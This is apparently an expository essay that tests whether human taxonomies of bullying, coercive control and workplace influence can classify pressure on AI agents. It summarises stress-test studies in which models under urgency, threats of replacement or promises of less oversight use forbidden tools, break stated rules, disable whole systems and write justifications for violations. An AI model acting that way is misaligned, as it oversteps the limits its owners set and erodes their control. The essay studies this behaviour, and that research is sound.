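# Classifying pressure on AI agents with research on workplace bullying, coercive control and interrogation

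## What counts as pressure on an AI agent

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools such as email, files or code to act on someone's behalf over many steps. People, and sometimes other AI systems, try to push agents into breaking rules, giving away data or doing bad work. Their methods can closely resemble workplace bullying, control by an abusive partner or a tough police interrogation, and researchers have sorted those human methods into categories. Researchers have only recently begun to ask whether the same categories fit what people do to models, and whether any of them helps predict that a model will fail.

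In an invented case, a letting company uses an agent to keep its records, with a standing rule that the agent may not delete the deposits ledger. At ten to five, a tenant writes to the agent in a channel that staff and tenants share. He is furious that the ledger lists a debt he says he has paid, and he wants the file deleted before the office closes.

The company is the agent's *owner*, the person or organisation the agent works for. The tenant, like anyone else who talks to the agent, is a *non-owner*. Both terms come from *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), a study in which twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break agents that had email accounts, a chat server and control of their own virtual machines. *Agents of Chaos* warns that a displayed identity does not verify a person's authority. An agent has little to check that identity against, because it has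 only its *context*, the text before it when it produces its next output. Here the context includes the company's rule, the tenant's messages and whatever the agent's tools have returned.

A well-behaved agent refuses to delete the ledger. Such a *refusal* is largely a product of *safety training*, a late stage of a model's development in which people or other models rate its answers and the developer adjusts the model towards the better-rated ones. According to *Blind Compliance* (Ackles and Whitson, 2026), training on ratings has the side effect of inclining models to seek the approval of whoever is judging them. If this is right, a furious tenant is withholding approval that the agent has been trained to seek.

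*Pressure* is anything in a message or a situation that makes refusing, delaying or following a rule seem to have worse consequences. Those consequences don't have to be real, so the tenant's anger and his five o'clock deadline count as pressure even if he has no power over the agent.

A request to delete a file is an instruction, not pressure, and experiments do not always separate the two. In *Workerville*, a simulated workplace for agents, Luo, Mao and colleagues (2026) replaced a supportive supervisor with an adverse one, and the rate of unauthorised disclosure rose by 46.8 percentage points. But the adverse supervisor both pushes for speed and asks outright for restricted material, while the supportive one reminds the agent of its safeguards, so we can't tell how much of the rise is due to pressure and how much to obedience. *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (2026) separates them better. A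 manager complains about the size of a mailing up to six times across a working day, but no message mentions or permits the forbidden act. If the agent asks for clarification, it gets one of five stock replies that don't permit anything either, so any breach has to start with the agent.

### Persuasion, deception and coercion

The tenant has several ways to get what he wants. *Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026) sorts them by the process through which each one influences the target.

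*Persuasion* gives the target information, arguments or framings to reason with, without lies or threats. The tenant might argue that a ledger with a known error is worse than no ledger. *Deception* makes the target believe something false, such as that the company's director approved the deletion this morning. *Coercion* threatens or imposes penalties so that the target changes course to avoid them. The tenant might say he will have the agent shut down by Monday.

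It is not obvious that the last of these can work on software. Smith and colleagues argue that it can, because even an agent with no experience of harm may have "functional dependencies" that someone else can damage, such as a task to complete, tools it relies on or a performance score. Their definition requires only a negative consequence that affects what the agent does next.

Plain anger fits this scheme badly, because a man who only shouts has given no argument, told no lie and made no threat. Smith and colleagues list social pressure among the techniques of persuasion, but shouting hardly seems to be persuasion. It is therefore useful to classify pressure separately by its source. *Social pressure* comes from what someone says, such as blame, threats or pleading. *Situational pressure* comes from the task itself, such as a deadline, a missing resource or a permitted route that does not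 work. Suppose that neither a tenant nor anyone else writes to the agent, but the disk is full, a backup must run at five, the form for requesting more space returns an error, and the deposits ledger is the largest file on the machine. The agent is still under pressure to delete the same file.

Jiang and Tang (2026), in *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, make nearly the same distinction. Two of their three sources of pressure, scarce resources and obstacles in the environment, do not come from a speaker. They call the third social inducement, which covers urgent, pleading or aggressive users who do not change the formal task but "raise the perceived cost of refusal or delay". *AgentDecept* (2026), a test of deceptive behaviour in agents that use tools, instead divides its tasks by how the pressure is delivered. In 204 tasks, the pressure arrives as a separately scheduled event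 that presents a rival directive or incentive. In the other 273, it is implicit, and an agent may encounter it through a tool's response or a service limit. Some agents never encounter the pressure that the designers set up because they take a path that avoids it, which hardly ever happens with an angry message.

### Three kinds of failure

An agent under pressure can fail by committing a *forbidden act*, which in the invented case means deleting the ledger. It can also keep the rule but make a *concession out of proportion to the complaint*, such as deleting every record that mentions the tenant and permanently leaving the shared channel. Or it can avoid both but then do the afternoon's accounts badly, which is a *measurable drop in the quality of its work*.

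Shapira and colleagues saw a disproportionate concession happen. In a dispute over keeping something confidential, an agent that had no tool for deleting an email disabled its entire email client, without any reliable check that the secret was gone. (An appeal to guilt figures in another of their cases, which belongs with coercive control.)

Concessions are the hardest of the three to score, since giving way is often correct. The tenant may really have paid. The design in *Correction or Manipulation?* (2026) handles this by applying identical pressure to an agent when it is right and when it is wrong. The experiment first puts each question to the agent several times without pressure and keeps only the questions on which its answers agree. Giving way to a user who is right then counts as a hit, and giving way to one who is wrong counts as a false alarm. Signal detection theory, a standard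 tool for studying judgements of this kind, turns the two rates $H$ and $F$ into a sensitivity and a bias:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

where $z$ converts a rate into a position on the normal curve. An agent that gives way to 80% of all challenges, sound or not, has a sensitivity of zero and a strong bias towards conceding. Someone who looked only at the sound challenges would think it admirably open to correction. A further condition merely asks the agent to double-check its answer, which shows how often answers change with no pressure at all.

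Researchers have to measure the three kinds of failure separately because they can move in opposite directions. Jiang and Tang gave agents tasks that conflicted with a rule, such as a ban on flying when only a flight could meet the deadline. Under high pressure, GPT-4o's safety adherence (the average share of applicable constraints it met at each step) fell from 0.711 to 0.545. Its rate of reaching the goal, which includes successes where it broke a rule, rose from 0.609 to 0.690. A score based only on reaching the goal would have suggested that pressure improved its performance. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, both figures fell. These models are old and newer ones may behave differently, but the measurement problem does not depend on the model.

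Different pressures also lead to different failures. Luo and colleagues had separate judges score unauthorised disclosure, destructive operations and deficient work. Replacing protective colleagues with harmful ones raised destructive operations by 47.5 points and disclosure by 21.4, whereas switching supervisors had raised both by about 46. A claim that some category of pressure "predicts failure" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the kind of failure.

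### What the human categories were for

Research on workplace bullying measures how much mistreatment people experience at work and what harm goes with it. Its best-known instrument, the Negative Acts Questionnaire-Revised, lists 22 negative acts. Respondents rate how often they experienced each one in the past six months, for a total score between 22 and 110. *Association between workplace bullying and burnout, professional quality of life, and turnover* describes a Korean version in which 12 items concern personal bullying, 7 concern the work itself and 3 concern intimidation. In *Identification of Workplace Bullying*, Erwandi, Kadir and Lestari (2021) tested an Indonesian version on 3,140 employees, who also completed scales of distress and satisfaction with life.

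Research on coercive control describes a pattern of domination in intimate relationships. Its central text, Evan Stark's *Coercive Control*, shaped legislation in England and Wales. Stark argues that the control lies in the pattern rather than in any single act, so it won't show up in a list of incidents.

Interrogation researchers classify the methods police use to obtain statements. Older schemes divide them into two types, such as information-gathering and accusatorial. Palo Alto University's *On the road to better justice* also describes a more detailed scheme from 2013, in which Kelly and colleagues sorted 71 techniques into six domains by what each is meant to achieve.

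None of these researchers set out to predict whether the target would break a rule. On the bullying questionnaire, for example, a worker who gives in to every demand can have the same score as one who resists them all. A later paper, *First, Do No Harm*, comes closer by relating scores on a short form of the questionnaire to misbehaviour at work, with negative emotions and moral disengagement as the links between them. But it studies how mistreatment affects people's conduct in general. It doesn't test whether a person gives in to a particular demand from a particular bully, which is the question that matters for the tenant and the ledger.

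### Four tests of a borrowed taxonomy

A set of categories that helps us understand people can still be useless for models, so it needs to pass some tests before anyone relies on it.

*Coverage* is whether every tactic in use has a place in the scheme. Schemes that describe what one person does to another will tend to have few places for the full disk and the broken form, although bullying questionnaires do include items such as unreasonable deadlines. A scheme can also have categories that stay empty. Ackles and Whitson divide Stark's material into twelve categories that can operate without a body, such as isolation, surveillance and degradation, and others that need one, such as physical violence and reproductive control.

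The categories should also be *distinct*, so that each tactic belongs in only one. This is difficult even for the tactics people use on each other. According to Deaconu, Gupta and colleagues (2026) in *Do Influence Tactics Matter?*, Kipnis and colleagues asked 165 managers to describe their successful attempts to influence others at work, extracted 370 tactics and sorted them into 14 groups. The groups overlapped so much that they ran a second study, with a 58-item questionnaire, and ended with eight groups. Smith and colleagues instructed AI agents to use only persuasion, only deception or only coercion, but still needed automated graders to catch agents that strayed, for instance by making false claims. They also point out that the three often work together in practice, as when a good argument gives the target an excuse to yield to a threat.

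*Agreement between coders* means that two people who read the same message with the same definitions choose the same label. Raw agreement overstates a scheme's reliability when one label is common, so researchers often report Cohen's kappa, $\kappa = (p_o - p_e)/(1 - p_e)$, where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. If two coders each call 10% of messages threats and they agree on 90% of all messages, $p_e$ is 0.82 and kappa is a mediocre 0.44. The target's behaviour also needs coding, which is no easier. *Conduct Under Pressure* (2026), which compares sixty models on situations such as a user who insists that 5 × 9 is 54 and gets angrier each turn, treats its labels as judgement calls and poses as a research question which of them need a human coder.

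The last test, *predictive validity*, is how much knowing a tactic's category improves a forecast of whether the target will fail. A taxonomy could pass the other three tests and still have no predictive value, and its value for AI agents can't be inferred from studies of people. In *Social Influence Pressure on LLM Agents in Delegated Audit Judgment* (2026), some agents received a career inducement along with a request to bend an audit judgement, and others received a neutral sentence instead of the inducement. Most studies of human auditors support the expectation that an inducement moves people towards the wishes of whoever offers it. The agents yielded less often with the inducement, in 52 of 1,484 trials (3.5%) against 194 of 1,484 without it (13.1%). Many reported the matter upwards instead. The three GPT-6 models did so in 72% of trials when an audit partner made the offer, against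 1% with the neutral sentence. So the category "inducement" has some predictive value for these models, but the effect is the opposite of what the human theory predicts. The effect also depended on who made the offer. The same inducement from a chief financial officer had no significant effect on yielding, because the GPT-6 and Claude models seldom yielded to that officer even without it.

### Whether anyone has applied the human instruments to models

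A search of work published up to early December 2026 found one study that applies coercive-control categories to pressure on a model and none that codes such pressure with a workplace-bullying questionnaire.

In the one study, Ackles and Whitson read a single widely shared jailbreak (a text written to get a model past its safety training) line by line against Stark's categories. They use the categories as heuristics "rather than as a coding instrument", which rules out testing agreement between coders, and they report no failure rates. They make a good case that the categories fit that document, but they do not examine whether the fit helps anyone forecast a failure.

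Several other studies come close to this approach. Luo and colleagues adapted a questionnaire from organisational psychology, the Counterproductive Work Behavior Checklist, but it describes harmful conduct by employees, and they used it to score what the agents did. *Agentic Relationship Harm* (2026) has a codebook that draws on Stark, but its labels mark the help that a model gives to users who want to manipulate other people. *Lumen-bench* (2026) does vary the pressure on models, by adding one sentence to a request, but its five types of pressure all come from classical social psychology. Deaconu and colleagues come closest in method. They turned items from a validated questionnaire on influence at work into prompts for eight tactics and measured the quality of the resulting code. But their questionnaire covers the ordinary ways colleagues influence each other, including flattery and reasoned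 argument, most of which are not bullying.

No bullying questionnaire was found, but one may still turn up in the new literature on users who mistreat AI systems, which includes *How AI Assistants Respond to Repeated Abuse* (2026) and *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026). For now, testing whether the human categories predict failure in models requires matching them, after the fact, to experiments designed with other labels.

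## Workplace bullying: deadlines, workload and blocked tasks

Workplace bullying is a good place to start that matching because much of it isn't verbal. Bullied employees report insults and ridicule, but also too much work, too little time and missing information, all of which an agent can encounter.

### Repetition, duration and unequal power

Heinz Leymann, a psychologist in Sweden, began to study hostility between adults at work in the early 1980s. He called it *mobbing*, a word that the ethologist Konrad Lorenz had used for groups of small animals that threaten a larger one. *El Contenido y Desarrollo del Mobbing en el Trabajo* (Leymann, 1996), the Spanish translation of an article first published in English, defines mobbing as hostile and unethical communication that one or a few people direct systematically at someone who becomes unable to defend themselves. It has to happen at least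 once a week for at least six months. On this definition, mobbing differs from an ordinary conflict only in its frequency and duration, not in what people do to the target.

Leymann's main example is Eva, whom a large prison hired to run its canteen more cheaply and serve healthier food. The trouble began because management never told the six cooks that it wanted these changes. They thought the new methods were Eva's own idea, gossiped about her and ignored her instructions. The gossip and daily quarrels caused much of the harm. Eva asked several times for a description of her responsibilities, but management treated the requests as insubordination. It eventually ordered her to take sick leave, and she lost her job after more than two years on leave.

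Leymann turned more than 300 interviews into a list of 45 such acts. *Leymann inventory of psychological terror (LIPT)* (Langevin, François and colleagues, 2012) describes its five groups. In the German version, 11 acts stop the target from speaking up, 5 isolate the target, 7 discredit the target's work, 15 damage the target's standing with colleagues and 7 threaten the target's health. The inventory has no total score, and a single act counts as mobbing if it meets the weekly and six-month criteria. In a test on 7,694 French employees, this strict standard identified only 40% of those who said they had suffered psychological violence at work, but it excluded 97% of those who said they had not.

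Ståle Einarsen, Helge Hoel and Guy Notelaers developed the Negative Acts Questionnaire-Revised and published their analysis of it in 2009, using answers from 5,288 employees in the United Kingdom. According to the Bergen Bullying Research Group's *NAQ validated in new paper*, the items formed three factors (groups of items whose answers tend to rise and fall together), covering personal bullying, work-related bullying and physical intimidation. Employees who saw themselves as bullied scored higher on all 22 items, including those about deadlines and workload.

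The items avoid the word "bullying", but some versions add direct questions about it. Erwandi and colleagues showed respondents a definition of bullying before asking those questions. It requires negative actions that persist over time and a target who has difficulty defending against them, and it explicitly excludes one-off incidents.

In 2000, the management researcher Bennett Tepper introduced a narrower concept, *abusive supervision*. It is a subordinate's perception that a supervisor engages in sustained hostile verbal and nonverbal behaviour, excluding physical contact. Unequal power is part of the definition because the abuser is always the supervisor, but the concept covers little about the work itself, such as deadlines or workload. For an AI agent, nearly all abusive supervision would be in the wording of messages.

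The time limits in these definitions do not transfer to agents. Leymann wanted to know how intense mobbing has to be to make people ill, not how much pressure makes them give in. An agent may also finish its whole job in minutes, so duration would have to be measured in conversation turns rather than months. Unequal power transfers better, because an owner can rewrite an agent's instructions or take away its tools, and the agent can do neither to its owner. But the tenant who demands the deletion of the ledger has no such power and sends only one angry message, so he isn't a bully by the standards of this research, even if the agent does what he wants.

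### Which negative acts an agent can encounter

UC San Diego's *Negative Acts Questionnaire-Revised (NAQ-R)* lists the items in full. No study has used them to code pressure on models, so the matches in this table are judgements about what each act would amount to for an agent.

| Act on the questionnaire | Nearest equivalent for an agent | Where the pressure lies |
|---|---|---|
| Unmanageable workload | More work than its limit on steps or text allows | The task |
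| Unreasonable deadline | A limit on steps, or a time limit that someone states | The task or the wording |
| Withheld information | Missing files, incomplete output from a tool | The task |
| Excessive monitoring | Logging and review of every action | The task |
| Loss of responsibilities | Loss of tools or permissions | The task |
| No answer, or a hostile one, on approaching someone | No reply to a request for clarification or approval | The task or the wording |
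| Ridicule, insults, reminders of mistakes | The same words in a message | The wording |
| Hints to quit the job | Talk of replacing the agent | The wording |
| Gossip and rumours | Nothing, unless the words enter its context | The wording, at most |
| Shouting, sudden anger | Furious text | The wording |
| Shoving, violence | None | None |

Deadlines are hard to classify because a deadline given to an AI agent may not limit how much it can do. A person with an hour left has limited time to work, but an agent in an experiment is usually only told that an hour remains, and it may have as many steps available as before. A cap on steps is a real limit even if no one mentions it.

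The questionnaire's three groups also don't match the distinction between social and situational pressure. Several of the person-related acts change the task. If the agent asks the letting company's office for more disk space and nobody answers, that is one of the acts listed as person-related, but the agent faces a practical obstacle. Shouting is in the physical group, but it can also be done in text. Leaving out the acts that require a body loses little, since Leymann found that physical violence was very rare in mobbing at work.

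A few work-related items have no convincing equivalent for AI agents. Tasks below one's competence can humiliate an employee and stall a career, but an agent has no career. An agent also has no sick leave or holiday, so the item about pressure not to claim them has no equivalent unless we count pressure not to ask for a human's approval.

The more serious problem is that none of the 22 items describes a permitted way of doing the job that does not work. Withheld information and unanswered requests come close, but they involve another person's conduct, whereas a form can return an error without anyone being hostile. Much of the experimental evidence on agents under pressure involves this kind of obstacle.

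### PropensityBench

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi et al., 2025) tested twelve models on 5,874 tasks. Each task gives the agent a role in a simulated workplace, some tools for looking things up and two tools that can finish the job, one safe and one dangerous. The agent's instructions name the dangerous tool, warn against using it and describe the harm it would cause. The tasks cover cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical security and self-proliferation (an AI system spreading or entrenching itself). The tools are simulated, so no run causes actual harm.

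The safe tool always returns an error, even when the agent calls it correctly. The error comes with a notice that the fault lies in the system behind the tool, not in the agent's request. This notice is meant to stop the agent from trying to debug the problem. The forbidden tool finishes the job immediately and requires no inputs, so it is easier to use.

A run starts at level zero, where the agent has only the task and up to twelve turns to complete it. If it gives up or uses all its turns, it receives a message pressing it to finish and gets up to twelve more. There are twelve messages, each more intense than the last, starting with automated notices and escalating to messages from executives and board members. The whole history stays in the agent's context. The run ends when the agent calls the forbidden tool or gets through the twelfth message without calling it, so a run lasts at most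 156 turns. A model's score is the percentage of runs in which it called the forbidden tool, with the four risk areas weighted equally.

Each of 979 scenarios appears six times, once for each dimension of pressure. In the *time* dimension, the stated deadline shrinks from more than six months away to less than an hour. *Financials* covers losses the business will suffer. *Resource deprivation* covers dwindling memory, processing power and reliable data. *Self-preservation* covers the agent losing functions or being replaced, which belong with threats of shutdown. In *power-seeking*, the agent is offered more authority, recognition and access, and in *evaluation awareness*, it is told that fewer and fewer of its actions will be checked.

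An offer of authority and a promise that nobody will look are not really pressure in the sense used so far. The offer adds a reward for finishing, and the promise makes breaking the rule less risky. Neither makes refusing any worse, except that the agent forgoes something. As on the bullying questionnaire, closer monitoring increases the pressure in the time dimension, where checks go from monthly to every second, but in the evaluation dimension the pressure increases as monitoring disappears.

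The table shows each model's score before any message and by the end of the run, and the dimensions where its final score was lowest and highest. Scores are percentages of runs.

| Model | Before any message | By the end | Lowest dimension | Highest dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 2.2 | 10.5 | Evaluation, 8.5 | Time, 12.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6 | 12.2 | Power, 7.2 | Resources, 17.3 |
| o4-mini | 7.8 | 15.8 | Power, 13.5 | Resources, 18.7 |
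| Qwen 2.5 32B | 4.9 | 22.9 | Self-preservation, 18.1 | Financials, 30.2 |
| o3-mini | 15.6 | 33.2 | Self-preservation, 26.3 | Resources, 41.4 |
| GPT-4o | 4.7 | 46.1 | Self-preservation, 35.7 | Evaluation, 55.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.9 | 55.4 | Power, 49.5 | Financials, 61.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.6 | 66.5 | Evaluation, 65.7 | Financials, 68.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.5 | 68.0 | Power, 58.1 | Evaluation, 77.4 |
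| Qwen 3 8B | 57.8 | 75.2 | Power, 67.8 | Self-preservation, 72.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7 | 77.8 | Resources, 70.3 | Financials, 82.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1 | 79.0 | Power, 73.9 | Time, 81.8 |
| Average | 18.6 | 46.9 | Power, 42.8 | Financials, 49.0 |

GPT-4o came out in May 2024 and the newest of the twelve models in the first half of 2025, so their scores are not a reliable guide to how current models behave. The GPT-6 models in the audit experiment, for example, often reported improper inducements. The comparisons between conditions are more likely to remain useful than the absolute scores.

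When Sehwag and colleagues asked the models directly whether they were allowed to use the forbidden tool, the models said no in more than 99% of cases, so ignorance of the rule does not explain the failures. General ability did not protect the models either, since a model's score was almost uncorrelated with its standing on a popular chatbot ranking (a coefficient of about 0.10). The risk area made more difference, with average scores of 34.1% in biosecurity and 55.5% in cybersecurity. Giving the forbidden tool a harmless name, which is relabelling rather than bullying, raised scores further.

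The results by dimension suggest that the category of pressure is a weak predictor of failure. The averages range from 42.8% to 49.0%, a gap of about 6 points, whereas the most and least resistant models differ by 68.5 points. The two dimensions closest to work-related bullying, time (46.4%) and resource deprivation (48.2%), rank in the middle.

That comparison slightly understates the differences between the categories, because runs that failed before any message arrived count equally towards all six dimensions. After subtracting the average rate of these early failures, 18.6%, messages about power coincide with a rise of about 24 points and messages about money with a rise of about 30. The strongest dimension therefore comes with roughly a quarter more additional failures than the weakest. The dimension matters quite a bit for some models. GPT-4o used the forbidden tool in 55.2% of runs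 when the messages promised less oversight and in 35.7% when they concerned its own survival. But the order changes from model to model, and five of the six dimensions rank first for at least one model. The order means little for Qwen 3 8B, whose results varied by up to ten points between repetitions. Knowing the dimension would help someone forecast failures only if they also knew how the model in question responds to it.

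The six dimensions may also differ less than their names suggest, since all of them reached the agent as messages. The agent lost no memory in runs under "resource deprivation", and there was no real clock in runs under "time". It had up to twelve turns at every level, no matter how little time was left according to the messages. The only obstacle outside the messages was the broken safe tool, which was the same in all six dimensions.

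### Whether the messages or the broken tool did the work

Models were already under situational pressure at level zero because the safe tool they were permitted to use was broken, although Sehwag and colleagues call the level-zero score a measure of propensity without pressure. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score of 37.1% is therefore how often it used the forbidden tool when the safe one failed and nobody was pressuring it. On average, 34.9% of a model's failures came at level zero. The share was 75.7% for Qwen 3 8B and 4.7% for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

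The rise from 18.6% to 46.9% can't simply be attributed to the content of the messages either. Each message started another round of up to twelve turns, with more errors from the safe tool and more chances to use the forbidden one. Because the score counts a failure at any point, it can't fall as rounds are added. Twelve messages containing only "please continue" would probably have raised it somewhat too.

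The published figures do allow a rough check. Let $f_k$ be the share of all runs that fail at level $k$, which is the model's final score multiplied by the proportion of its failures at that level. The failure rate among runs that have survived until then is

$$h_k = \frac{f_k}{1 - \sum_{j<k} f_j}.$$

If the broken tool alone were responsible, and each round offered about the same temptation, this rate should stay level or fall from one round to the next. It should tend to fall because the scenarios in which the agent is easily tempted drop out first. Between level zero and the first message, the rate falls from about 57% to 14% for Qwen 3 8B and from 7% to 2% for o4-mini. But it rises from 4% to 28% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and from 4% to 11% for GPT-4o. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, it falls only from 37% to 34%, a smaller decline than one would expect if the most easily tempted runs had already ended.

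Receiving a message therefore very likely affected Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, but these rates show no sign of much effect on Qwen 3 8B. The timing of GPT-4o's failures also suggests an effect, since more than 90% of its forbidden calls came immediately after a pressure message, without another attempt at the safe tool.

It remains unclear whether the *pressure* in the message caused the models' behavior. GPT-4o abandoned the task at about half of all levels, more often than any other model. An agent that stops and is then asked again, even politely, may take the new message to mean that stopping was the wrong answer. Many of the models' explanations cited the pressure, but a model's account of why it acted is not reliable evidence of the cause.

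A cleaner experiment would have four conditions, pairing a working or broken safe tool with pressing or neutral messages, and the same number of rounds in each. The main results of *PropensityBench* cover only a broken tool with pressing messages, plus the opening round before the messages start. They show that many models from 2024 and 2025 would eventually use a forbidden tool when the safe one kept failing and the pressing messages continued, but not how much the messages contributed.

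### The same obstacle with and without urgency

Jiang and Tang come closer to separating the two. Their 1,000 tasks include 50 medical scenarios that they added. The rest come from three existing tests of agents, which cover travel planning, websites and a wide range of software tools. Each task has explicit rules and a low-pressure and a high-pressure version. In one pair, an agent must get someone to Tokyo by nine in the morning without flying, but the fastest train arrives five hours late. In the low-pressure version, the agent explains that no permitted route exists and refuses. When the request stresses urgency, the agent searches the trains, tries again without success and books a flight "as an exception". The obstacle is the same in both versions, so the difference must come from the urgency or from chance.

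Their medical example is less well matched. In the low-pressure version, a parent asks for an antibiotic for a feverish child. In the high-pressure version, a doctor lies unconscious at a remote outpost in a blizzard, a colleague is dying of sepsis, and the agent controls a locked medicine cabinet. The second case has more pressure, but it is also a different moral problem, in which many people would think the agent should break the rule. If many of the pairs are like this one, part of the measured effect comes from the change of situation.

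Across all the tasks, every model followed its rules less well under high pressure. Adherence fell most for Gemini 2.5 Pro, by 0.224, and least for Llama 3 70B, by 0.034. Even without the added pressure, no model met more than about 71% of its constraints. GPT-4o's goal success rose as its adherence fell, most likely because it broke rules to reach more goals. This isn't certain, because the score also counts a well-explained refusal of an impossible task as a success.

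In a smaller preliminary study without the urgent language, Jiang and Tang made the travel tasks longer, or had the tools return occasional errors, incomplete results and badly formatted text. Both changes reduced the share of constraints that the plans satisfied, and the drop was larger for requirements the user had stated explicitly than for common-sense ones. (Long tasks raise questions about fatigue that belong with repeated demands.) The tool results are evidence that an unreliable environment can cause failures without anyone applying pressure, but they may not be evidence that the agent chose to break rules. An agent that receives half a list of hotels may exceed the budget because it never saw the cheaper ones.

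Telling GPT-4o to criticise its own plan for violations before acting did not help. Its adherence fell by 0.180 under pressure, compared with 0.166 without the instruction. Jiang and Tang conclude that reflection makes matters worse because a capable model uses the extra reasoning to build a better excuse. A difference of 0.014 is too small to support that, particularly as the larger of the two Qwen 3 models they tested did slightly better with reflection (a fall of 0.122 instead of 0.130). Repeating the rules prominently in the instructions did not protect GPT-4o either, and its adherence fell by 0.172. The repetition did raise the same Qwen model's adherence under pressure, from a low 0.328 to 0.409.

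There is some evidence that the agents made excuses for breaking rules. A judge model scored each agent's written reasoning from 0, for a principled refusal, to 5, for an elaborate justification of breaking the rule. Its scores agreed well with those of human raters on a sample of 300 (a weighted kappa of 0.817). GPT-4o averaged 4.6 and Qwen 3 8B only 1.6, which suggests that Qwen, the weaker model, often lost track of a rule where GPT-4o justified breaking it. But higher scores did not reliably come with larger declines in adherence. Llama 3 70B scored 3.5, and its adherence hardly changed.

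### Shielding the planner from pressure

If the perception of pressure causes the failures, removing it should prevent them. Jiang and Tang tried this with a method they call *pressure isolation*. One call to the model turns the user's messages and the raw tool errors into a short, unemotional summary of the goal and the current state. A second call, the planner, chooses what to do from that summary alone. In the letting company's case, the summary would include the tenant's dispute over a debt and demand that the ledger be deleted by five, but not the fury or the repeated failed attempts to get more disk space.

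Jiang and Tang write that this "effectively mitigates the safety collapse" and confirms that violations come from perceived pressure rather than task difficulty. The measured effect is smaller than these claims suggest.

| Model | Fall in adherence, ordinary agent | Fall with isolation | Adherence under high pressure, ordinary agent | Adherence under high pressure with isolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
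| GPT-4o | 0.166 | 0.146 | 0.545 | 0.561 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.224 | 0.125 | 0.468 | 0.558 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 0.130 | 0.047 | 0.328 | 0.354 |

With isolation, Gemini 2.5 Pro's fall in adherence under pressure shrank by almost half, while 88% of GPT-4o's fall remained. About two thirds of Qwen 3 32B's apparent improvement, which was the largest, came from a lower starting point, because its adherence under low pressure dropped from 0.458 to 0.401 when it used isolation.

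The benefit may be limited because a summary can't remove all the pressure without changing the task. It can leave out the tenant's anger, but not his five o'clock deadline, which is part of his request, or the full disk, which a planner needs to know about. Even a calm summary leaves the agent with a goal it can't reach within the rules. This would explain why most of GPT-4o's decline remained, and it fits *PropensityBench*, where a substantial number of failures came before anyone had sent a message. Alternatively, the summaries may have let some of the urgency through. Jiang and Tang don't report checking what the planner received, so we can't tell from their results which explanation is right.

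## Workplace influence tactics: demands, flattery, favours and authority

Bullying questionnaires record what other people did to a worker, whether or not those people gained anything by it. Research on workplace influence covers how people get bosses, colleagues and subordinates to do what they want, so it also includes data on which methods succeed.

### From 370 tactics to eleven

Kipnis and colleagues reduced 370 tactics used by managers to eight groups: assertiveness, ingratiation, rationality, sanctions, exchange, appeals to superiors, blocking and coalitions. Yukl (2013) reports in *Power and Influence in Leadership* that a later analysis of how people influence their own bosses supported six of these groups, but not blocking or sanctions. In a separate series of studies over more than a decade, Yukl and colleagues questioned the targets of influence as well as the people trying to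 exert it. They identified nine tactics and later added two more, apprising and collaboration.

*How do I get my way?* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2017) pooled 49 independent samples, with 8,987 participants, to measure how each of the eleven tactics relates to people's work and working relationships. Six tactics were associated with better outcomes, and pressure was associated with worse ones. Only rational persuasion was associated with better outcomes in every comparison, such as the one between requests made up and down the hierarchy. The table's last column shows which tactics Deaconu and colleagues turned into prompts for their coding experiment.

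| Tactic | What the person making the request does | Outcomes in people | Tested on models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational persuasion | Gives arguments and evidence that the request serves the work | Better | Yes |
| Apprising | Explains how the target will benefit personally | Better | No |
| Inspirational appeals | Appeals to the target's values or emotions | Better | Yes |
| Consultation | Asks the target to improve or help plan a proposal | Better | No |
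| Collaboration | Offers help or resources for carrying out the request | Better | No |
| Ingratiation | Flatters the target or expresses confidence in them | Better | Yes |
| Exchange | Offers an incentive or a favour in return | No significant effect | Yes |
| Coalition | Enlists other people or cites their support | No significant effect | No |
| Personal appeals | Asks out of friendship or as a favour | Neither better nor worse | Yes |
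| Legitimating | Cites rules, contracts, precedent or authority | Neither better nor worse | Yes |
| Pressure | Demands, threatens and keeps checking | Worse | Yes, in two versions |

These are mostly correlations, so some of the harm linked to pressure may be a cause of it rather than a result. Managers probably make more threats to people who are already working badly.

The tenant's simple demand that the letting company's AI agent delete the ledger was hard to classify as persuasion, deception or coercion, but it fits this scheme. However, the scheme mostly ignores whether a claim is true, so citing the director's approval counts as a legitimating tactic even if the director never gave it.

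A tactic that produces better outcomes also isn't necessarily more likely to get a yes. Yukl distinguishes *commitment*, where the target makes a real effort, from *compliance*, where the target does the minimum, and *resistance*. Open Education Alberta reproduces figures from a 1992 study by Falbe and Yukl in which pressure led to commitment in only 3% of cases, compared with 23% for rational persuasion and 90% for inspirational appeals. But pressure produced compliance in another 41%, so it got at least grudging cooperation 44% of the time, not far below the 53% for rational persuasion. Minimal compliance is enough for the tenant if the agent deletes the file, so ranking tactics by the quality of the resulting work could be a poor guide to which ones get an agent to break rules.

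### Influence tactics in coding prompts

The questionnaire that Deaconu and colleagues used has four items for each of Yukl's tactics, and each prompt using a tactic had to cover all four of that tactic's items. The flattering prompt, for example, praises the model's skill, mentions hard problems it has solved and calls it the most qualified for the job. A neutral prompt contains only the request for code.

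Their eight tactics include two versions of pressure, so they cover only seven distinct tactics. They dropped the other four because these made little sense in a single request to a model. Apprising requires a plausible personal benefit to offer, and they could not think of one. An offer to collaborate might make the model wait for the user, and consultation would invite suggestions instead of a finished solution. Coalition tactics overlapped with legitimating ones and required several people to coordinate.

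These omissions suggest that the scheme fits models imperfectly, but they are partly due to the use of a single request. A user can consult an agent that works over many steps, and other agents can back up a request. Apprising can also be written into a request, since the audit experiment offered agents a career inducement (and they yielded less often). The omissions also limit the comparison with people, because three of the four missing tactics are among the six associated with better outcomes in humans.

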